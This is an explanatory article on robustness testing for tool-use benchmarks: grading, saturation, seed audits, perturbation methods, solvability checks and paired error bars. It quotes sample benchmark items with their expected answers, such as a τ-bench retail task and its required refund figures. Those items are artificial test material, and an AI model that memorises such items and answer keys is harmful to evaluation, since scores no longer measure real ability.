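# Making tool-use benchmarks harder: longer context, noisy queries, extra tools and weaker documentation as robustness tests

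## Tool-use benchmarks and how they saturate

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to look up an order, change a booking or run a calculation. This is usually done through tool calling, also known as function calling. A developer gives the model a list of functions. When the model selects one, it outputs the function's name and input values, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. A tool-use benchmark consists of requests, functions and a grader, which is the program or model that determines whether an attempt succeeded.

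The best models now get close to full marks on some tool-use benchmarks. Researchers have both written new benchmarks and made the old tasks harder by adding longer context, noisy queries, extra tools or weaker documentation. To judge whether the second approach works, we need to know what the original benchmarks measure without these changes.

### A tool call

NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a documentation page for people who run such tests, has an example about as small as they come. A user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco and New York. The model has one function available:

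`get_weather(city: str, units: str = "celsius") -> dict`

The right response is two calls:

`get_weather(city="San Francisco")`
`get_weather(city="New York")`

The function line is a compact schema. It specifies that `city` is text and that `units` defaults to Celsius, so the model can omit it. Schemas in actual benchmarks usually add a description in ordinary language. The name, description and parameter schema together make up the tool documentation, which is normally the only information a model has about a tool. The tool list consists of the tools whose documentation the model receives.

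Most requests need a little more interpretation than this. In one item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of a well-known benchmark for the Inspect testing software, a user chatting about a game in which a six comes up 60% of the time asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The available function calculates the probability of k successes in n trials, so the model has to recognize that a six counts as a success and pass on 20 trials, 5 successes and a probability of 0.6.

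### Two ways of grading

The easiest check is to look at the call itself. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, presented by Patil, Mao and colleagues in July 2025, parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form that separates the function name and each argument. The grader then compares these parts with a stored answer key. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows the file layout, with one file of test items per category and a separate folder named "possible_answer". The grader doesn't run the tool, so the method scales to thousands of functions. However, the key must list every acceptable value. If it lists only "New York" and the model writes "New York City", a sensible call can fail.

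BFCL has grown beyond single calls to include multi-turn tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-step tool use, lists four categories of these tasks: base, missing function, missing parameter and long context.

The other approach grades the result, regardless of the steps the agent took to reach it. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it act, works as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It has a policy document to follow and tools that read and write a database. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one state that the annotated solution would have produced.

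In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent may look up any information and word its replies in any way. It passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to the correct credit card, and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of the two checks, so failing either gives zero.

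Grading a task by the final state of the database only works if the task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran a model on each draft task, read the transcript, removed ambiguities from the customer's instructions and repeated the process. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones with low success rates. They note that an agent can still pass while violating the policy, because the database would look the same if it issued a refund without first getting the required confirmation.

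τ-bench also introduced pass^k, a reliability measure that gives the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. Unless otherwise stated, τ-bench scores are for single attempts.

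*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to talk them through it. A program combined small faults, each with a known fix, into 2,285 tasks, and the developers sampled 114 of them for the benchmark. The grader checks assertions about the final state, for instance that the phone has service. The program also verifies that each task is solved once all its known fixes are in place, and not before.

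### What "static" means

Researchers call these benchmarks static because every model faces the same tasks with the same right answers. In τ-bench, the conversation varies between runs because a model generates the customer's messages, but the databases, policies and goal states stay the same. El Filali and Bedar trace the practice to a time when models gave one output per input and an average over a fixed dataset was often an adequate summary of performance (*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026).

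The word "saturation" is a bit misleading for agent benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had been extensively reviewed before release, and found 28 that needed repair. Some had tests that rejected valid solutions, while others relied on software packages or web pages that had since changed. The repairs raised some agents' accuracy by more than ten percentage points but lowered that of the two weakest agents.

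The τ-bench tasks have needed similar attention. Princeton's HAL agent leaderboard uses a subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The other 24 had problems such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, so it's unclear what a perfect score on the original 50 would mean.

### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often benchmarks saturate, using 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable, so it no longer separates those models. When scores cluster well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation.

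Their saturation index starts from the scores of the top five models. Write s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth best and n for the number of test items. Then:

- m = √n, an "effective" size, which stops the very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis
- SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), the expected noise in the difference between the two scores
- R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, the gap measured in units of noise
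- S = exp(−R²), the index

A gap much smaller than the noise gives an index near 1, and a gap of twice the noise gives about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

I put more weight on the general picture than on that count, because when the researchers used three top models instead of five, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but more than half of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation bands.

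The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower saturation, but this is partly because the formula includes the number of test items, n. More items mean less expected noise, so the same gap between models yields a lower index. Using more items is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

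Most surprisingly, benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the data doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy.

### How much room is left

Models have almost no room left to improve on the τ²-Bench telecom tasks. When Barres and colleagues released the tasks in June 2025, the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49%. In autumn 2026, the top three scores on *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, were 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. With 114 tasks, a score of 99.1% means one failure. The leader was, unexpectedly, JT-35B-Flash, but flagship models from the largest labs do just as well. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6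 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The saturation index is about 0.995 when calculated from Artificial Analysis' first and third scores instead of the first and fifth.

Sierra, which develops these benchmarks, released the newest one, τ³-bench, in March 2026. It is much harder than the earlier versions. It includes a banking domain with 698 internal documents, in which the agent has to find the relevant policy, and often the relevant tools, before it can act. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. By autumn, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* had reached 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%.

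So about half the points are still to be gained, but the leaders are again within a point of each other, and the index would again be close to 1. The index uses the best observed score as an estimate of the highest achievable score, so it cannot by itself distinguish a solved benchmark from a hard one on which the leaders have similar scores. Artificial Analysis has already replaced the banking test in its composite index with a benchmark that has a private test set. Among its reasons for that round of changes, the firm said it wanted to prevent gaming and reduce saturation.

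A single model's scores can differ widely across the family. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, another tracker, lists Aleph Alpha's published scores for its Kolibri-1 model: 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking.

BFCL is harder to sum up in one figure because its categories differ so much. In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they probably have less room to improve in those categories.

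### Where a high score comes from

The simplest explanation for a score of 99% is that the model can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a defect in itself, because models that cluster at the top of a valid benchmark may simply have the ability it tests.

Another possibility is exposure to the test data. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench's tasks along with its code, so the tasks could end up in a later model's training data. Exposure can also come from the harness, the software that runs the agent and supplies its prompt. The maintainers of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results after discovering that the worked examples in its prompt included test tasks.

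The third possibility is that the test is tidier than the work it represents. Yao and colleagues kept the database schemas, tools and policies as simple as they could, because this made the tasks easier to annotate and keep consistent. Their retail agent chooses among 15 tools, all documented by the people who built the benchmark. The customer's instructions were edited over several rounds to remove ambiguity. A grader that expects one final state more or less requires this simplicity and clarity. But a company's tool list may be long and badly documented, and its customers don't edit their requests for clarity.

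Sierra's voice tests, in which agents handle customer-service tasks over a simulated phone call, give some idea of how much clean audio can matter. Systems from three providers solved between 31% and 51% of the tasks with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. *τ-Voice*, the accompanying paper, reports that the systems retain 30–45% of text capability with the noisier audio, but it appears to compare them with text models that reason at length before answering, which score about 85%. Text models without such reasoning score about 54%, so much of the gap between voice and text comes from the kind of model and not from the noise.

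The same logic applies to text. A researcher can take an existing benchmark task (the seed task) and change its conditions (a perturbation) to produce a variant with the same correct outcome. If a model solves the seed task but fails the variant, its original score may have depended on the tidy conditions. Variants can sometimes expose memorised answers too, but this is a side benefit, since the right answer usually stays the same. It is a separate question whether variants also make a saturated benchmark useful again for comparing models.

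Researchers commonly make tool-use benchmarks harder in four ways. They add long or distracting context, so that the model has to find the request and the relevant facts among material it doesn't need. They reword the user's query or add typos or irrelevant remarks, without changing what the user wants. They add tools to the list, some of which closely resemble the right one. They also weaken the tool documentation by cutting descriptions or giving functions and parameters less helpful names.

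## Generating a harder variant and checking that it can still be solved

Any of these four changes can make a task impossible instead of harder, and you can't tell which happened from a low score alone. A variant is solvable if the agent can still reach the correct outcome with the information and tools it has. To make variants solvable and comparable, researchers need to audit the seed tasks, decide what to change and what to hold fixed, write the variants, test whether each is solvable, and freeze the text so that every model gets the same version.

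An invented task makes the steps easier to follow. On Monday, 7 December 2026, a user tells a calendar assistant: "Move my dentist appointment from 3 pm Thursday to 10 am Friday." The model knows the date and has two tools:

`find_event(query: str) -> list`
Searches the calendar and returns the id, title and start of each matching event.

`update_event(event_id: str, start: str) -> dict`
Moves an event. Write `start` as DD/MM/YYYY HH:MM.

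A search for "dentist" returns one event, `e17`, which starts at `10/12/2026 15:00`. The right next call is `update_event(event_id="e17", start="11/12/2026 10:00")`. The grader passes the attempt if `e17` now starts at 10 am on 11 December and nothing else in the calendar has changed.

### Auditing the seeds

For the appointment task, an auditor would check that the calendar has only one dentist appointment at 3 pm on Thursday, that Friday at 10 am is free, and that the answer key has 11 December and not 12 November. Well-known benchmarks fail checks this basic. Princeton HAL left 24 airline tasks out of its clean subset of τ-bench. Some of them have the wrong passenger details in the key, and some have past dates that make the requested action impossible. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on Princeton's leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on the 26 clean tasks.

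Faults like these distort the measured effect of a perturbation. Suppose that no agent could pass the 24 faulty tasks, and that a perturbation made an otherwise perfect agent fail a fifth of the other 26. Its clean score, meaning its success rate on the unperturbed seeds, would be 52%, and its score on the variants would be about 42%. The drop, which is the difference between the two, would be about 10 percentage points, although the effect on sound tasks is 20. (The real tasks can't all be impossible, since the best agent scores more than 52%.)

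Ambiguous seeds are harder to reason about because they can shrink or inflate the drop. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies seven airline tasks in τ²-Bench for which the policy supports more than one answer. For example, customers in basic economy may upgrade their cabin, and customers in other cabins may change flights, but the policy does not specify whether a basic economy customer may upgrade and then change flights. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% of attempts at the rest. Results on the seven also varied about 1.6 times as much between runs of the same model. A perturbation could cause a model to switch from one defensible reading to another, and the grader would record this as fragility. The maintainers have since revised all seven tasks in τ³-bench, but they did so one by one without changing the policy, and two tasks that depend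 on the upgrade clause now have opposite answers.

Some faults survived those revisions. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. The repaired tasks were also in Japanese, but translation probably didn't raise the score, since the model's score on the unrepaired airline tasks fell from 95.1% to 85.4% when they were translated.

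Yano and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring code. It treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, and left an attempt out of the average if the error persisted after three retries. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often returned empty replies, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks with the original code, but 28.7% when they counted the excluded attempts as failures. With the original code, a perturbation that made a model return more empty replies could therefore raise its score. The correction made little difference to the scores of strong models.

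Graders can also give wrong verdicts on sound tasks. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full records of 496 attempts at tool-calling tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The disagreement rate was 9.8% for τ²-Bench retail, 13.5% for MCP-Atlas, 20.0% for BFCL v4 and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench. In one case, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but failed because the answer key required "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the request on to a human without returning anything. It received full marks because the expected outcome was an unchanged database. Such a grader can hide a drop in performance, since an agent that gives up when confused may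 still pass.

Another problem with LiveMCPBench is that a language model writes new grading criteria on each run. In 23 complete runs with the same set-up, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this spread comes from variation in the agent's behavior, but one run still isn't enough to establish a drop of a few points.

The expert review took about 11 minutes per task, so a careful audit of 50 seeds is roughly a day's work. Language models can do some of it for less. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, and asked them to find contradictions. In one scientific benchmark, for example, an instruction named one data file while the solution read another. Five models together found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks, for under $15. The best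 single model found 13. However, Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an auditing agent to check 3,337 tasks from 23 agentic and tool-use benchmarks. The agent flagged a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 20.6% of them. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings from well-known benchmarks of several kinds. If that rate holds for tool use, the agent correctly found a major issue in about 15% of the tasks, not counting any it missed.

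A researcher can drop a faulty seed or repair it, but a repair may change its difficulty. Buchanan and colleagues describe two ways of fixing Terminal-Bench tasks whose instruction and test didn't match. Z.ai added what the test checks to the instruction, which gives away part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test to accept any correct solution. Relaxing the test seems better for seeds, because it keeps the wording and difficulty that the perturbation is supposed to change.

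### What to change and what to hold fixed

The usual aim is to change one thing and keep the user's goal, the starting database, the grader and the harness the same. Here is one valid and one invalid variant of the appointment task for each kind of change.

| Change | Valid variant | Invalid counterpart | Check that catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Fifty old messages about flat-hunting precede the request; one mentions a dental check-up in March | One message, from the dentist, withdraws the Friday 10 am slot | People who haven't seen the key write down the correct outcome |
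| Noisy query | "hi can u move my dentist appt, the 3pm thurs one, to 10am fri? thx" | "Move my dentist appointment to Friday morning", with nobody available to answer questions | People fill in the arguments from the new wording alone |
| Extra tool | `update_reminder`, which changes when the phone alerts the user | `reschedule_event`, which also moves appointments | A strong model tries the task without `update_event` |
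| Weaker documentation | The date format is missing from `update_event`, but search results still show it | The format is missing, and searches return only an id and a title | A reviewer traces each argument to something the agent can read |

The extra reminder tool is a distractor because it resembles what the task needs but doesn't help. Whether `reschedule_event` causes trouble depends on the grader. A grader that compares calls with a key listing only `update_event` will fail an agent that did the job properly, while one that compares the final calendars will pass it as long as the new tool really works. The tool may not work, because researchers sometimes need only a tool's documentation to lengthen the list. If it is a dummy that returns "success" without moving anything, a sensible agent could call it and fail. Combinations of tools also need checking. Adding `create_event` and `delete_event`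 would let the agent replace the old appointment with a new one, which would have a different id and might fail even a comparison of calendars.

The missing date format is easier to overlook. A model using the American date order might write 11 December as `12/11/2026`, which the tool would accept as 12 November. If the search results contain `10/12/2026 15:00` for an appointment on Thursday the 10th, the agent can infer that the day comes first. If they contain only an id and a title, it has to guess. Whether the deletion is valid therefore depends on the environment, and nobody can judge it from the edited documentation alone.

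An invalid variant is sometimes worth keeping with a new answer key. "Move my dentist appointment to Friday morning" is a reasonable test of whether the agent asks for a time, as long as asking is now the correct answer. But this is a new task, and comparing its score with the original mixes robustness with the ability to ask for clarification.

### Writing variants by rule or with a language model

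A program can generate some variants by rule, for instance by deleting every date format from the documentation or adding the same fifty messages to every task. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated all the variants in *ToolRobustBench* this way. They built 40 simulated tools that always return the same output for the same arguments, and sampled 16 of them for the main experiments. They kept a seed only if running its reference call gave the expected result. A program then applied 14 kinds of change to 48 seeds at light, medium and heavy strengths, so each variant can be compared with its seed.

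Each operation has a score for how much information it degrades, and the program stops with an error unless these scores rise from light to heavy. This makes the strengths reproducible but doesn't guarantee that heavy variants are harder for models. A heavy variant with an explicit error message was sometimes easier than a lighter one with ambiguous results.

Rules are less useful for natural wording. A language model can turn the appointment request into a hurried text message, but it can also drop the time by accident. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, an early attempt to automate such rewriting, worked with question-answering tasks instead of tool use. One seed is a school arithmetic problem: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so how much does she make? The six operations are:

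- asking a different question about the same facts
- asking a question that needs more steps, such as how long she will take to save $100
- rewording the facts
- adding irrelevant facts, such as how much milk her cows produce
- changing the facts, and so the answer
- asking about part of the skill, such as which steps the solution needs

Only rewording and adding irrelevant facts are meant to keep the original answer. The other changes produce new questions, which were harder to get right. GPT-4 wrote each variant and then checked it. It also wrote a wrong answer, which the check had to reject. For 96 arithmetic problems, GPT-4 produced 90 acceptable rewordings and 90 acceptable versions with irrelevant facts, but only 55 acceptable harder questions.

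The 96 problems were those GPT-4 had already solved from a set of 100, so its score on the originals was 100% by construction and could only go down. Some of the drop might have appeared even if GPT-4 had answered the same problems again. This selection also can't reveal a misreading that GPT-4 made both when writing a variant and when checking it. The results for other models are more informative. ChatGPT's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell by 12 points when the facts were reworded, padded or changed, and by 32.5 points on the new questions.

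### Testing whether a variant is solvable

The easiest test is to replay the reference solution on the variant and see whether the grader passes it. This catches broken tools and wrong keys, but not a missing date format, because the reference solution already contains the date in the right form. A replay shows that the correct outcome is possible, but not that the agent has enough information to find it.

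Failed attempts can help identify faulty tasks. *SENTINEL* (2026), a project on training tool-using agents, compared 2,572 failed attempts at banking tasks from the τ-bench family with the reference actions. It found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the reference actions depended on something that the policy and the user's instructions left open or contradicted.

Another way to check solvability is to have strong models attempt each variant. Repeated success by several models is good evidence that a variant is solvable. A single success is weaker evidence, since the model may have guessed the date format. Failure is even weaker evidence that a variant is unsolvable, because a fair variant can still be too hard for current models. Yano and colleagues used only one model, GLM-5.2, to verify their tasks, and they acknowledge that some invalid tasks may remain.

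Zheng and colleagues went further and measured how often their hardest kind of change left the task solvable. It removes evidence from a tool's output, and models succeeded on only 14.2% of these variants on average. A human annotator looked at 60 of them and judged whether the answer was still recoverable:

| Strength | Human could recover at least part of the answer | At least one of seven models succeeded |
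|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 47.9% |
| Medium | 70% | 52.1% |
| Heavy | 35% | 2.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is convincing for the light variants, but not for the heavy ones, 65% of which the annotator judged unrecoverable. If those judgments are right, even a perfect agent would score about 68% across the three strengths, compared with an average clean score of 98%. The true ceiling may be lower, because the 68% includes partial answers, which the grader doesn't accept. It may also be higher, because the annotator saw only the damaged output, while the models also had the original request. Either way, unrecoverable tasks probably account for a good part of this drop.

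### Freezing the variants: AgentNoiseBench

Once a variant has passed its checks, saving the exact text ensures that a later model faces the same task. This is straightforward for a single request or a tool list, but harder for a conversation, where the next message depends on what the agent just did.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AgentNoiseBench*, which adds noise to τ²-Bench and several other benchmarks. They used logs of real users interacting with agents to choose kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. User noise consists of ambiguity, contradictions, redundant information, changes of topic and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise consists of failed calls and of results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with useless data. It doesn't change the tools' documentation.

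A language model writes the noise. The researchers kept this model fixed and searched for the system prompt that made its noise most harmful to a reference agent:

θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is a user message or a tool result, G is the model that writes the noise, θ is its prompt, A is the reference agent (o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI) and L is the loss in that agent's performance. The winning prompt, θ*, was then used for every model tested. The noise can still differ between agents on the same task, because agents that take different paths receive different messages and tool results.

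The paper also defines success more strictly, requiring a correct final result and valid steps throughout. An agent that deviates because of noise therefore fails even if it recovers. This excludes lucky passes. But the check targets deviations caused by noise, which can't occur in a clean run. It may therefore add to the drop in scores by making the grading of noisy runs stricter.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench and in VitaBench, whose tasks include deliveries and in-store services. They also used 500 questions that require searching for several facts. Each model attempted each task four times. Some of the τ²-Bench results, with reasoning turned on:

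| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Across all models and benchmarks, the average relative loss was 20.8%, so the drop in percentage points was smaller. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise near the beginning or end.

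The researchers also conclude that reasoning offers little protection, because models often treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an argument around it. If anything, their τ²-Bench results suggest that reasoning helps. When tool noise was added, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning and from 0.71 to 0.48 without it. Most of the other models tested both ways also lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning.

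Surprisingly, tool noise hurt o3 the least of any model on τ²-Bench, even though the noise was optimized to hurt o3. The optimization may have had little effect, or the solvability requirement may have favored noise that o3 could handle.

The biggest open question about the benchmark is how well that requirement worked. The paper reports no human check of solvability and no count of rejected noise. In one of its examples, a user asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record has one bag in economy, while the noisy tool result has three bags in first class. The agent can't know the correct answer unless another lookup returns the true record. Another example replaces the result with a "service unavailable" error, which is fair only if a retry can succeed. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that tool noise does more harm because a model can often repair a garbled request but can't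 infer a fact that the tool failed to supply. This explanation is plausible, but a task that depends on such a fact may be unsolvable.

The detailed airline tables appear to contain a copying error. For all 16 models, the score with limit-probing questions is identical to the clean score, and the score with ambiguous requests is within 0.1 points of the score with misleading tool results. Comparisons between individual kinds of noise are therefore unreliable. GPT-5.2's nine-point drop with user noise is better evidence of fragility than its 20-point drop with tool noise, because the paper's examples of noisy requests still contain the user's question, and the agent can still look up the answer.

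## Measuring the loss between the original and the variant

In AgentNoiseBench, noisy requests lower GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 72%, a drop of nine percentage points, or 11% of its original score. Researchers use both figures, sometimes under the same name, "robustness", and the choice between them can change which of two models looks more fragile.

### The common measures

Let C be a model's clean score and V its score on the variants.

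- **Absolute drop:** C − V
- **Relative drop:** (C − V)/C
- **Retention:** V/C, or 1 minus the relative drop
- **Mean over m types of perturbation:** (V₁ + … + Vₘ)/m
- **Worst type:** the lowest of V₁, …, Vₘ
- **Worst case per task:** the share of tasks that the model solves under all m perturbations
- **pass^k:** the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks

The mean score across perturbations, the score on the worst perturbation type, and the share of tasks solved under every perturbation are easy to confuse. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks under five perturbations, and each perturbation makes it fail two tasks that it solves under the other four. Its mean and worst-type scores are both 80%, but it solves no task under all five.

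The worst perturbation type also tends to look worse than it is, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. If a model's true success rate is 80% under each of five perturbations, and each is tested on its own set of 100 tasks, the lowest of the five scores will average about 75%.

Researchers can also compare the original tasks and their variants on pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced to measure the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Pass^k magnifies small losses. If a perturbation cuts the chance of success on every task from 95% to 90%, the single-attempt score drops by 5 points, while pass^8 drops from 66% to 43%.

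*Robustness* doesn't always refer to perturbations. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses the word for pass^3 divided by the single-attempt score. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks on every run scores 1, even if slightly rewording those tasks would make it fail.

### When the two drops disagree

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 25 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in realistic software. Each task had 12 variants with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information, and each model attempted each version once. Three of the results:

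| Model | Clean | Variants | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0% | 24.1% | 7.9 points | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0% | 7.1% | 4.9 points | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 7.1% | 8.9 points | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more points than Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen3.8-Max lost a larger share of its original score. Xu and colleagues prefer this relative drop because a model with a low score on the original benchmark has few points to lose, so a small absolute drop could make it look robust.

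That's a reasonable argument, but dividing by a small clean score makes the result very unstable. Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12% is three tasks out of 25. With the same variant score and two clean successes, its relative drop would have been 11%. With four, it would have been 56%, the same as GLM-5.2's. Xu and colleagues call GLM-5.2 the least robust model on Toolathlon, but it differs from Qwen3.8-Max by only one clean task.

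It is best to report both C and V, so that readers can calculate either drop. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should probably look at V first, because an agent that scores 12% on both the original and the variant shows no drop but still performs too poorly to be useful.

### Matched pairs

Every variant has a seed, so a researcher can compare the two results task by task. Here is an invented example with 200 tasks, each attempted once in each version:

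| | Variant solved | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed solved** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **Seed failed** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The model lost 20 tasks and gained 8, and its score dropped from 90% to 84%. How precise is this six-point drop? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population and gives formulas for the uncertainty that results. For matched pairs, score each task +1 if the model lost it, −1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise:

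- mean difference = (20 − 8)/200 = 0.06
- variance of the differences = (28 − 200 × 0.06²)/199 = 0.137
- standard error = √(0.137/200) = 0.0262
- 95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0262, or about 0.9 to 11.1 points

If the researcher has only the two totals and treats them as independent, the calculation is:

- standard error of the clean score = √(0.90 × 0.10/200) = 0.0212
- standard error of the variant score = √(0.84 × 0.16/200) = 0.0259
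- standard error of the difference = √(0.0212² + 0.0259²) = 0.0335
- 95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0335, or about −0.6 to 12.6 points

Both intervals come from the same data, but only the second includes zero. Tasks that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other. Pairing removes this shared variation, while the independent calculation counts it as noise. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 330 tasks for the same precision.

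Showing that one model is more robust than another takes more data than showing that a single model's score has dropped. If two models' drops each have a standard error of 2.6 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the drops has a margin of error of about seven points, so we couldn't distinguish a six-point drop from a ten-point drop.

Extra variants of the same seeds help less than they seem to, because variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. Five variants of each of 200 seeds give 1,000 results, but if each seed's variants always succeeded or failed together, treating the results as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*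 (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. A simpler method is to average each seed's variants, then use the paired formula on the 200 averages.

### Why the clean tasks need rerunning

A model can fail a task it has just solved, even if nothing in the task has changed. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use in real products, reports that Kimi-K3, the best model tested, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on about 29% of the tasks. When three runs of a task give mixed results, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so on average two runs disagreed on about 19% of the tasks. Labelling one of these runs "clean" and another "perturbed" would have made roughly a tenth of the tasks appear lost and another tenth gained.

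Averaging over many tasks removes much of the variation between runs, but not all of it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero didn't remove the variation, because small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change a word. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then reached different solutions. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison of two runs has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a three-point drop could easily be noise.

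Single function calls vary much less. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 BFCL tasks, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed result. It also tested trivial changes to the prompt, such as collapsing spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. These barely moved average scores but changed which tasks passed.

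Chen and colleagues report that this reshuffling was 11 to 58 times larger than the variation between identical runs. But they appear to compare the spread of individual task results with the spread of averages over 150 tasks, and averaging shrinks the spread by a factor of about 12 (the square root of 150). When both are measured the same way, the prompt changes caused about one to five times as much variation as rerunning did, and for Llama 3.3 70B they caused about the same amount.

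The paired interval allows for random variation in single attempts, as long as the errors on different tasks are independent. It does not cover anything that affects a whole run, such as an updated model, a temporary problem at the provider or a lower token limit that ends attempts early. Comparing new variant runs with a published clean score mixes these effects with that of the perturbation. It's therefore better to run seeds and variants together, in the same harness and the same number of times. Repeating attempts also narrows the interval. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance of a score.

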